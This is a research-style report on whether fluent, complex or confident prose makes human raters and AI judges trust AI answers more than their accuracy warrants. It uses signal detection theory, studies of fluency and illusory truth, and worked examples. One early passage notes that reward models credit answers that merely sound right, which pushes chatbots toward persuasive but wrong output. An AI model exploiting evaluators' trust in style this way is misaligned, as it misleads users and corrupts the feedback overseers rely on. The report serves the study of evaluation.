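# Does sophisticated prose make evaluators trust AI outputs too much?

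## The question and how to measure an answer

Evaluating AI outputs means judging whether an AI system's writing is good enough to approve, reward or act on. The evaluator may be a paid worker, an ordinary user or another AI system. Often the evaluator has no direct way to check the answer. People ask a chatbot about a rash because they don't know what it is, and a company may need to evaluate thousands of essays and legal memos that no program can mark. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write smoothly on nearly any subject, including subjects they get wrong. Researchers have therefore asked whether smooth, complex or technical wording makes evaluators trust AI answers more than their accuracy warrants.

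Accuracy here means whether an answer's claims are correct when checked against an independent standard. Style means the features of wording and layout that can change while the claims stay the same.

### Who judges AI answers

Developers hire people to rate answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the jobs the company gives crowd workers: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behavior). In preference selection, a human rater (anyone who scores or compares AI outputs, for pay or as a user) typically sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The recorded choices are called preference data.

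Training a chatbot takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. As *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes, reward models typically learn from pairwise choices in the style of Bradley and Terry, whose formula links choices to scores. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

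When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of winning, and when the gap is wide, the higher-scoring answer is almost certain to win. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The formula uses only which answer won, so r(A) goes up whether raters chose A because it was right or because it sounded right.

An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to score or compare outputs. Researchers use AI judges to rank models on benchmarks and as a cheap substitute for human feedback during training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that Anthropic uses its "constitution", a document of values and principles for its Claude models, when ranking responses in training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes organizations outside AI laboratories that let one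 language model audit another's work in code review, content moderation and compliance.

Evaluators' judgment matters most where no automatic check exists. A math answer can be checked against a key and a program can be run against tests, but a summary or a piece of advice can't be checked in either way. Training feedback for such tasks therefore depends on somebody's judgment. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant kinds are rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and preferences between pairs of answers.

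Users are also evaluators whenever they decide whether to rely on an answer. A user's mistake in believing a wrong answer affects that user and perhaps a few other people, whereas a rater who approves one contributes slightly to a training signal that shapes the answers everyone gets.

### What counts as sophisticated prose

Studies of "sophisticated" or "fluent" writing often mix several things that are worth keeping apart:

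- Polish: correct grammar, smooth transitions, tidy sentences. Polish tends to make a text easier to read. Psychologists use "fluency" for the ease with which a reader processes a text, so a text that is fluent in the everyday sense is "polished" here.
- Complexity: long or rare words and long, involved sentences.
- Jargon: the technical vocabulary of a field, whether or not the content needs it.
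- Length. An evaluator who prefers the longer answer when the extra length adds nothing has a verbosity bias.
- Formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type.
- A confident tone: flat assertion, few hedges.

Polish tends to make an answer easier to read, while complexity tends to make it harder. Long words should make readers trust an answer less if they take ease as a sign of truth, and more if they take difficulty as a sign of expertise. Each effect could hold for some readers and some tasks, so this report's question is unlikely to have a single yes or no answer.

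The effects of style on real preferences look uneven. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) measured nine style features separately in three collections of human choices between pairs of AI answers. More complex vocabulary went with 27% and 46% higher odds of being chosen in two collections, and had no significant effect in the third. A more authoritative tone went with 11% lower odds in one collection and made no significant difference in the others. The researchers kept only pairs of answers with similar meaning, but the meanings weren't identical, so some of these differences may come from content.

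*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of AI judges' preferences, lists assertiveness, technicality, linguistic complexity, readability, formatting and verbosity as separate attributes. Readability and linguistic complexity are both positively associated with the judges' preferences, at similar strength. This may be because good answers differ from bad ones in many ways at once, so the association for each attribute partly reflects the effects of others, such as depth, which also has a positive association. That explanation is likelier than the judges liking both easy and hard text.

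### Inflated trust

Trust is inflated when it rises without a matching rise in accuracy. Evaluators can show trust by approving an answer, scoring it higher, saying they are confident in it or acting on it. Higher trust alone does not show inflation, because evaluators would have good reason to trust polished answers more if those answers were right more often.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator reads 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. The evaluator does this once with the answers in plain wording and once with the same answers in polished wording, with no memory carried over between the two rounds.

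| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 9 | 18 |
| All answers accepted | 65 | 81 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 86% | 78% |

Both versions have 70 right answers, but the polished one inflates evaluators' trust. Acceptances rise from 65 to 81, and false acceptances, meaning approvals of wrong answers, double.

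Someone who looks only at the evaluator's total number of correct decisions could miss its excess trust in polished prose. The evaluator makes 77 correct decisions when the answers are plainly worded (56 right answers accepted and 21 wrong ones rejected) and 75 when they are polished. The total barely changes because the evaluator accepts more right answers when the wording is polished, but also more wrong ones.

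### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Polished prose could have misled the evaluator in two ways. It might have made the evaluator more lenient towards all answers, right or wrong, or it might have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes these two effects. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing faint tones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

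In the theory, each answer has some apparent merit to the evaluator. Right answers seem better on average, but some wrong answers seem better than some right ones. The evaluator accepts any answer whose apparent merit is above a certain level, called the acceptance threshold. Discrimination is the difference between the average apparent merit of right answers and that of wrong ones.

Two proportions are enough to estimate both. H is the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1, one standard deviation above the middle. Then

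d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A c of zero puts the bar midway between the two averages, a positive c means a stricter evaluator and a negative c a more lenient one. (The formulas assume that the two sets of impressions have the same spread. They also break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, and researchers then nudge the rate slightly inward.)

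For plain wording, H is 56/70, or 0.80, and F is 9/30, or 0.30:

d′ = 0.842 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.37

c = −(0.842 − 0.524) / 2 ≈ −0.16

For polished wording, H is 63/70, or 0.90, and F is 18/30, or 0.60:

d′ = 1.282 − 0.253 ≈ 1.03

c = −(1.282 + 0.253) / 2 ≈ −0.77

So both things happened. The bar dropped a good deal, and the evaluator also became worse at telling right from wrong.

If d′ had stayed at 1.37 and the evaluator had only become lenient enough to accept the same 63 right answers, F would be about 0.47, or 14 wrong answers accepted instead of 18. So roughly five of the nine extra false acceptances in the example come from leniency and four from poorer discrimination. Leniency alone would still have lowered the share of accepted answers that are right, to 82%, so a drop in that share is not enough to tell whether leniency or discrimination has changed.

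Leniency alone would also have raised the number of correct decisions, from 77 to 79, because most of the answers are right and the evaluator had been rejecting too many of them. The more lenient evaluator accepts seven more right answers and five more wrong ones, so leniency does more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is surely the case for a drug dose, though it may not be for a dinner recommendation.

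People differ on both measures. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, asked 274 Americans to judge 80 political headlines. On average, they called 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones true. Poor discrimination and a low threshold each predicted who would accept false headlines, and the threshold was the stronger predictor. The threshold is also worth watching for a theoretical reason. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the psychologist Unkelbach's proposal that ease of processing changes how ready people are to answer "true", whatever the statement says.

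Chen and colleagues had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The recommendation and the reviews stayed the same, but the attached account of how the assistant had reached its choice varied from nothing at all to a long walkthrough with assurances that it had verified every requirement. Where the reviews carried no restaurant names, the longest account made the judges more suspicious. The share of correct recommendations they wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60%, while they still caught at least 99% of the errors. Their overall rate of correct decisions fell from 80% to 70%, although their ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, measured by d′, did not decline (2.42 with no account, 2.68 with the longest). The effect came mainly from three of the five models. The review that exposed each error was always on screen, so the experiment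 provides little evidence about evaluators who cannot check.

In this report, a lower c always means more acceptance, but some papers use the opposite convention. Chen and colleagues count rejecting an error as a hit, so a more negative c in their paper means the judge is more inclined to reject. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to models that refuse dangerous requests, and a lower c means more refusals.

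The right remedy also depends on which problem an evaluator has. A higher threshold helps an evaluator who accepts answers too easily. One who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones needs better evidence or more skill, because a higher threshold would only make them reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested ways of making language models less susceptible to misinformation and found that most of them changed the threshold more than discrimination. On one model, Llama 3.1 8B, several interventions raised the threshold, c, by about 0.3 and barely changed discrimination, so the model accepted fewer true items as well as fewer false ones.

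### Testing style with content held fixed

A valid test presents the same answer in two styles, with the same claims, and compares evaluators' verdicts. Any consistent difference is then due to style. Comparing polished and clumsy answers from different models reveals little, because stronger models tend to write better and know more, so evaluators who favor polished answers may simply be favoring the better ones. The test should include both right and wrong answers to measure how often evaluators accept each (H for right answers, F for wrong ones). Without both rates, we can't tell whether polished prose makes evaluators more willing to accept any answer or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

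In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) test AI judges of scientific ideas by measuring how much a judge's score changes when an idea's presentation changes but its substance does not. If the judge ignores style, the score should barely change. They point out that a judge giving every idea the same score would also pass this test, despite being useless. So as well as restyled versions of their 600 ideas, they included versions with the substance hollowed out, with flaws in the logic, or with real substance added, to check that the judge notices these differences.

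It is hard to change a text's style while holding its content fixed. One of their restyled versions adds descriptive detail and another states the claims with greater certainty. But "this treatment will work" is a stronger claim than "this treatment may work", and a worse one if the evidence is weak. Style and content are especially hard to separate when tone or length changes, so an evaluator who reacts to either may be reacting to a real difference in content.

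It is reasonable to like clear writing, because clear answers are easier to use and their errors are easier to find. The qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal gives separate marks for substance and for style and language. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), human examiners and an AI judge, GPT-4o, both marked exam papers written by language models. Their marks were broadly similar for style but differed sharply for substance. GPT-4o praised the use of legal provisions and the flow of the logic, and largely overlooked weaknesses that the examiners had flagged, even though it had access to the correct legal analysis. The study does not establish that good prose caused the oversight, but because style and substance were marked separately, we can see that the disagreement was mainly about substance.

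Most preference data records only which answer a rater thinks is better, which combines the rater's judgments of accuracy, style and everything else into one verdict. Because the rater must pick one of the two answers, the data also can't be used to measure the rater's threshold for accepting an answer. Raters who keep choosing the better-written of two answers with equal content have a style bias, which may be reasonable if they were asked which answer they would rather read. This bias becomes inflated trust when better writing also makes them more likely to believe an answer, or to choose a wrong answer over a right one.

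## Theories of why wording changes belief

Researchers have offered at least five explanations of how wording could change what a reader believes, and they don't all point the same way.

### Processing fluency

The best-known explanation starts with a feeling. Reading takes effort, and readers have a rough sense of how much. The explanation has three steps:

1. Something about the text, or about the reader's past, makes a statement easy to process.
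2. The reader feels the ease but doesn't notice where it comes from.
3. Because the reader is wondering whether the statement is true, the ease seems to bear on that question, and the statement seems truer.

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews many things that make a statement easier to process, including earlier exposure, strong contrast between print and background, rhyme, regular spelling and coherent text. People seem unable to tell these sources of ease apart, so ease that has nothing to do with truth can still make a statement seem true. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on contrast and repetition. The theory predicts that people will believe AI answers more when they use short words and simple sentences than when they are complex.

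If the error comes from mistaking why a text is easy or hard to read, noticing the real reason should correct it. A reader who realizes that faint print makes a page hard to read should stop holding the difficulty against its claims. Garcia-Marques et al. suggest that people who know why a statement feels familiar may be able to avoid mistaking the feeling for truth. By the same reasoning, a warning that a chatbot writes smoothly even when it is wrong should make its smoothness less persuasive.

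The effect of ease also depends on what readers expect. In an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants read real words, pronounceable nonwords such as HENSION, and awkward strings such as STOFWUS, and later had to pick out the items they had seen before. Real words were the easiest to read, but the pronounceable nonwords produced the most false recognitions, apparently because people don't expect a nonword to be easy. That experiment tested memory, but Hansen and colleagues found a similar pattern in judgments of truth, where ease had an especially strong effect when an easy statement followed a run of moderately easy ones. So polish may raise trust less when all of a chatbot's answers are polished than when a rater compares a polished answer with a clumsy one.

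Psychologists disagree about why ease makes statements seem true. Béna, Mierop and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Valence Matching in the Truth-by-Repetition Effect*, list three possible explanations. Ease may be pleasant, and "true" is a pleasant answer. Ease may strengthen whatever judgment people are making. Or people may have learned from experience that easy statements tend to be true. To test the first explanation, they had 238 people answer "true" or "false" by clicking on pictures, a week after reading half of the statements. For some participants "true" went with pleasant pictures, such as a butterfly, and for others with unpleasant ones, such as a snake. Repeated statements seemed truer in both groups. The effect was larger with pleasant pictures, but the difference was small and a Bayesian analysis was inconclusive. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness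 of Information* adds evidence for learning, since a merely pleasant feeling shouldn't make information seem more fake.

### When ease is a good guide to truth

If people have learned to trust ease, perhaps they were right to. Reber and Unkelbach argue that they often are. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it yields true beliefs often enough, and they set "often enough" at better than chance. They then apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

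P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and they assume that earlier exposure makes true and false statements equally easy to process. The formula then reduces to P(true), the share of familiar statements that are true. So a statement that is easy to process is probably true as long as most of the statements a person encounters are true. They think this condition is likely to hold because speakers usually say what they believe. A fact also has one true version and many possible false ones, so people should hear the true version more often than any particular false one.

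Their example has 100 familiar statements, of which 90 are true. A reader calls 60% of them true, close to the 59% that one experiment found for repeated statements. The reader is then right about 54 true statements and 4 false ones, or 58% in all, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

This defense is modest, because a reader who called all 100 statements true would be right 90% of the time. If true and false statements are equally easy to read, ease can make the reader more willing to accept statements, but it can't help the reader tell which are true. Even if most statements are true, ease helps an evaluator choose between right and wrong AI answers only when the right ones are easier to read.

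In *Truth feels easy*, Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2021) report five experiments with 712 participants. People found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, and the same held for arithmetic. But when they didn't know whether statements were true, the true ones felt no easier than the false ones. Ease seems to follow from what readers already believe, so it offers little help to an evaluator who can't check an answer.

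People can unlearn the association between ease of reading and truth. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, trained some participants on statements of known truth, in which the easy-to-read ones were always false and the hard-to-read ones always true. Afterwards, these participants judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. The reversal also occurred when training varied ease through color contrast and the test varied it through repetition. If trust in ease is a learned habit, a warning may do less to change it than experience would. Raters who regularly find out which smooth answers were wrong should come to distrust smoothness, but they need that feedback to learn.

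### Difficulty as a sign of depth

A reader can also take difficulty as a compliment to the writer. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation assume that others are cooperating with them. One of Grice's principles, the maxim of manner, tells speakers to avoid obscurity and to be brief and orderly. A reader who expects a writer to follow it, and who finds the text hard, may reason like this:

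1. The text is hard to follow.
2. The writer would have made it as clear as the subject allows.
3. So the subject must be hard.
4. Someone who can write about so hard a subject must know a great deal.

Any mistake is in the second step. Some of a text's difficulty comes from its subject and some from avoidable choices, such as needless jargon. A reader who assumes the writer made no such choices attributes all of the difficulty to the subject.

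In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues that readers of admired intellectuals too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp." His explanation depends on trust and authority, since readers give this credit only to obscure writers they already have reason to respect. Sperber also argues that overappreciation can escalate as it spreads through a population, because each admirer gives others a further reason to assume that the obscure passages are worth the effort.

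This account predicts that complexity and jargon raise trust among readers who cannot check the content, whereas processing fluency predicts that they lower it. Experts should react differently, because they can often see that simpler wording would have been enough. On this conflict, the results of Daniel Oppenheimer's experiments on needlessly long words and Kimmo Eriksson's on irrelevant equations lean in opposite directions.

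Both accounts could be right about different readers. A teacher marking a student's essay has no reason to assume that it is as clear as it could be, and may just find convoluted sentences annoying. Someone reading a famous physicist may well assume that the writing is as clear as it could be. Chatbot users who think of the chatbot as a vast store of knowledge would probably be more impressed by jargon than those who think of it as a machine for producing plausible text.

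### The confidence heuristic

People who know a subject often speak about it with more certainty than people who don't, so a reader or listener who can't judge accuracy may take certainty as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this mental shortcut the confidence heuristic.

In three experiments, college students saw forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, who had estimated the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought that this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had more often been right about whether a stock would rise. Both beliefs were associated with their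 preferences.

A made-up case shows how this preference can favor the less accurate adviser. Suppose that seven of ten stocks rise. A moderate adviser gives each stock a 70% chance of rising, and an extreme adviser gives each a 95% chance. Both are right about the direction of seven stocks. But the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, a standard measure of forecasting error, is 0.21 for the moderate adviser and about 0.27 for the extreme one. The extreme adviser's added confidence gives no more information about which stocks will rise.

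The third experiment also suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking had a stronger preference for the extreme adviser, so the heuristic may not be mere laziness. The heuristic should weaken once people see an adviser's record, since errors look worse when the adviser was certain.

Price and Stone's advisers expressed their confidence in numbers, whereas a chatbot usually expresses it through tone. Readers may respond to the two differently, since answers with an authoritative tone had no significant advantage in Chevi and colleagues' preference data. But a person can dislike a tone and still believe what it conveys.

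### Polish as a costly signal

Good prose takes time, but less for a writer who understands the subject. Such writers should therefore produce polished text more often than others, and readers can reasonably infer competence from polish. Economists call such evidence a costly signal. It is informative because less competent writers find it harder to produce. Once a language model can polish any text with almost no effort, polish no longer indicates competence.

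Suppose that 70% of answers are correct, and that polish appears in 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 42 are correct and polished, and 6 are wrong and polished. So

P(correct | polished) = (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.875

In this example, a reader who sees a polished answer should raise their belief that it is correct from 70% to 87.5%. An unpolished answer has a 54% chance of being correct (28 out of 52), so trusting polished answers more is good judgment.

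Now suppose that a model polishes every answer without changing how many are correct. Polish no longer helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so readers should still give each answer a 70% chance of being correct. A reader who keeps treating polish as a sign of correctness puts that chance at 87.5%, which is 17.5 points too high. That reader expects 12 or 13 errors in 100 answers, when there are actually 30.

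Polish becomes a weaker sign of correctness well before the model polishes every answer. If the model polishes a random half of the answers, polish appears in 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. A polished answer is then 76% likely to be correct, so about two-thirds of the original boost is gone. An unpolished answer is still 54% likely to be correct, but such answers are now half as common.

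When every answer is polished, readers lose a cue to which answers are correct, even if they fully adjust their trust. An evaluator who accepted only polished answers used to accept 60% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they tell the two apart) of about 1.1. Once every answer is polished, the same rule accepts everything and d′ falls to zero. Learning that polish no longer indicates correctness corrects the evaluator's overtrust but leaves d′ at zero.

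### A field test in scientific publishing

Scientific papers offer a test of this account outside the laboratory, because within a short period researchers began using language models to write them. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. To find papers written with a model's help, they compared each abstract's wording with the wording typical of human abstracts and of abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten.

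The study measured complexity with the Flesch formula, which combines average sentence length with average syllables per word. It used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints posted since 2023.

LLM-assisted papers were more complex on average. Greater complexity was associated with a lower chance of publication for these papers, but a higher chance for the others. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores from 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

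These associations are small. The supplement's coefficients for arXiv imply that 20 more points of complexity, or about one extra syllable in every four words, went with roughly 8% higher odds of publication for papers without signs of LLM use and 16% lower odds for LLM-assisted ones. Once Kusumegi and colleagues controlled for the month and the field, both figures shrank to about 4%. In the ICLR reviews, the same 20 points went with a score about 0.1 higher on a ten-point scale for papers without signs of LLM use and 0.06 lower for LLM-assisted ones. Even before LLMs began producing complex prose, complexity was a far weaker signal than polish is in the worked example. The reversal came mainly from word length and was much weaker for sentence length, though it also appeared for promotional language.

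The costly signal account predicts that the link between style and quality will disappear, but in this study it reversed. One possible reason is that authors with weaker work relied more on the model. Another is that reviewers had come to recognize model-written prose and rated it lower. The study can't separate these explanations because it measures quality by the judgments of reviewers and editors.

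For the same reason, the study is better evidence that complex writing lost its value as a signal of quality than that it fooled anyone. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM-written language often disguises weak research, but in their data the reviewers were, if anything, harder on the complex LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers are also experts who can examine a paper's methods, unlike most people who ask a chatbot for advice. The detector was applied only to abstracts and misses authors who heavily edit a model's text, and long words are not a direct measure of polish. Researchers also chose whether to use a model.

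### Predictions for novices and experts

Under all five accounts, style should matter less to people who can check an answer, but the accounts differ on which style is most persuasive to people who can't. The predictions for experts below come mostly from extending each account to readers who know the subject.

| Account | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | Trust plain, easy answers more, unless they notice an irrelevant cause of the ease | Smaller effect; their own field's jargon is easy for them, so it costs an answer little |
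| Ease as a learned cue | Trust easy answers more, and keep doing so without feedback | Ease is a better guide, because true claims they already know feel easier; feedback can reverse the habit |
| Difficulty as depth | Trust complex, technical answers more, especially from a source they respect | Hold needless complexity against the answer |
| Confidence heuristic | Trust confident answers more until they see the source's record | Smaller effect; they can spot confident errors |
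| Costly signal | Trust polished answers more, and too much if they don't realize that polish is now free | Rely on polish only for what they don't check |

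## Experiments on ease of reading and judged truth

The processing fluency account predicts that people are more likely to believe a claim when it is easier to read. Psychologists have tested this by changing the text color, the sentence structure, whether the sentence rhymes, and how many times people have seen the claim. In most of these experiments, the claim itself stays the same.

### Color contrast

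Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in easy-to-read colors (blue or red) and others in harder-to-read colors (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often than chance.

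The difference was small, at d = 0.13 (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015, *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score for easy-to-read statements would be higher than about 55% of the scores for hard-to-read ones, compared with 50% if color made no difference.

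Silva and colleagues list widely varying estimates from other experiments. Parks and Toth varied the typeface and found no overall effect, only an interaction of d = 0.12. Hansen and colleagues varied color contrast and got d = 0.51. Unkelbach got between 1.09 and 1.65, but first trained participants on how contrast related to truth, so those estimates partly reflect the training.

The most direct retest found no effect on judged truth. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies, one of them preregistered. They based the design on the experiment by Hansen and colleagues, in which ease had its strongest effect when an easy-to-read statement followed a run of harder ones. Aktepe and Heck varied the length of the runs, and in one condition they added a step to calibrate the colors, presumably because people's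 screens differ. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colors did affect reading. But neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected which statements people judged true. Aktepe and Heck then combined their results with the published ones and concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Their result also weakens the case that polish persuades most when it is unexpected.

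The effect has appeared in other online samples, though. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, varied both contrast and repetition. Participants read 28 trivia statements, then rated reworded versions of them mixed with new statements, each shown in either high or very low contrast, on a six-point scale. In the first experiment, half of the 264 participants rated how true each statement was and half rated how pretty it looked. In the second, 102 participants gave both kinds of rating, and they learned which one to give only after the statement had disappeared.

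| Difference in average rating, in points | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: repeated minus new | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Truth: high minus low contrast | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Prettiness: repeated minus new | not significant | 0.16 |
| Prettiness: high minus low contrast | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Contrast had a significant effect on judged truth in both experiments, but the effect of repetition was three or four times as large. The prettiness ratings show that participants noticed the contrast. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people can tell different kinds of ease apart and mostly use the kind that seems relevant to the question. People would then judge how a sentence looks mostly by how easily they can see the letters, and whether it is true mostly by how easily they grasp its meaning.

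Even the small effect on judged truth required a large difference in contrast. The low-contrast statements had a contrast ratio below 1.5, where 1 means that text and background are equally bright, so they were much fainter than the text people normally see in a chatbot's answers.

### Repetition

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported it in 1977. They gave students 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed about the same.

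Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak or null results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated an effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples. At this size, the average truth rating of repeated statements is higher than about 64% of the ratings of new ones.

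The effect depends heavily on what people do when they first see a statement:

- When people just read it, the effect was 0.47, and when they did some unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was, the effect was 0.42.
- When they judged whether it was true, the effect was only 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, also found no effect among people focused on accuracy, whether they saw few advertisements or many. Ye and colleagues think judging truth early may prompt people to use what they know. The protection from this early judgment seems to fade after about two days.

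This is fairly reassuring about paid raters who check accuracy as they read, but less so about users who skim an answer and see the same claim again a week later. Knowing the subject isn't enough by itself to prevent the effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating the claim that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots made people more inclined to believe it, including some who could name the kilt when asked.

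General warnings don't seem to help much. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that warned participants that some statements might be false and studies that didn't. This finding doesn't strictly contradict a theory based on mistaken feelings of ease, because the warnings didn't explain why a statement might feel familiar. Information about particular statements helped more. When people had some sign at first exposure that a statement was false, they later judged it, on average, slightly less true than new statements.

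Psychologists disagree about whether repetition makes people readier to answer "true" or worse at telling true statements from false ones. Schmidt (2025), in *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, compared mathematical models of both explanations and found more support for the second, although the first may still explain the effect under some conditions. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) models response times, and its results suggest both a bias toward answering "true" and faster accumulation of evidence for that answer.

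Researchers usually choose statements whose truth participants don't know. In the second experiment by Silva and colleagues, participants were close to chance at telling true statements from false ones in every condition of the final test (d′ was between −0.13 and 0.14), so their discrimination had no room to fall. These experiments can therefore show that ease makes people accept more statements, but they are poorly suited to showing whether it would harm an evaluator who can already spot some errors.

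### Learning to distrust ease

Unkelbach's training experiments showed that people can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. Silva and colleagues tested whether people learn this as readily when the ease comes from repetition as when it comes from color contrast.

In the first experiment, 45 students judged 60 statements with obvious answers, such as "A guitar is a string instrument", and were told after each one whether they were right. For 20 of the students, all the false statements were shown in high contrast. The other 25 had already read all the false statements earlier in the session. Everyone then judged a new set of obscure statements without feedback.

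The contrast group applied what it had learned in training, calling about 46% of high-contrast statements true, against 51% of low-contrast ones. The repetition group still called 62% of repeated statements true, against 54% of new ones, even though every repeated statement in the training had been false.

Unkelbach had found that people who learned to distrust high-contrast statements also came to distrust repeated ones. Silva and colleagues' second experiment, with 47 students in the analysis, suggests that this happens only when repetition alone makes some statements easier to read than others. Students trained to distrust high contrast judged statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. In line with their training, they called 69% of the low-contrast statements true and 62% of the high-contrast ones. But they also called 74% of repeated statements true and only 57% of new ones.

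Silva and colleagues' explanation is that a few minutes of training can't undo a lifetime of hearing true things more often than false ones. The samples are small, and repetition made statements easier to process than high contrast did. In the second experiment's final test, students answered about 0.7 seconds faster when a statement was repeated but only 0.3 seconds faster when it was in high contrast.

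If the pattern holds, feedback may correct an evaluator's trust in one feature of AI answers but not in others. For example, a rater who learns that several neatly formatted answers were wrong might start to distrust neat formatting but still believe claims that sound familiar.

### Sentence structure and rhyme

Changing a statement's contrast or repeating it doesn't change its wording, so neither really tests the effect of prose. Schmidt and Heck (2024) came closer in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, writing simple and complex versions of the same trivia statements. Their study was a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data, so a null result was as publishable as a positive one.

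In their first two online experiments, people took longer to process the complex versions but judged them true about as often as the simple ones. Both experiments had high statistical power, and repetition increased judged truth in them, as it usually does, so they probably didn't miss a sizable effect. Schmidt later argued in the thesis that fluency theory can accommodate this result only with the extra assumption that people discounted the difficulty as a clue to truth. If the theory can add such an assumption whenever a prediction fails, it is hard to refute.

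Experiments on rhyme have had more success. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) compared rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", with versions that didn't rhyme, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Each participant saw only one version of a saying. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 40 articles, notes that people judged the rhyming sayings to be more accurate. The effect shrank when the researchers told participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content. This is consistent with people mistaking a pleasing sound for truth, and it suggests that a warning works better when it names the feature responsible.

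A rhyming saying could be more convincing for reasons other than ease of reading, though. It may remind people of proverbs, which they associate with accumulated wisdom, and it is also nicer to hear. In a later study of advertising slogans, people who answered questions about the content didn't find rhyming slogans significantly more credible.

### When belief makes a text feel easy

Nahon and colleagues found that the link also runs from truth to ease, with statements people know to be true feeling easier to read. Their five experiments included a large preregistered replication. Another experiment found the same pattern when people listened to sums instead of reading them, and a third showed that familiarity with the statements couldn't explain the pattern.

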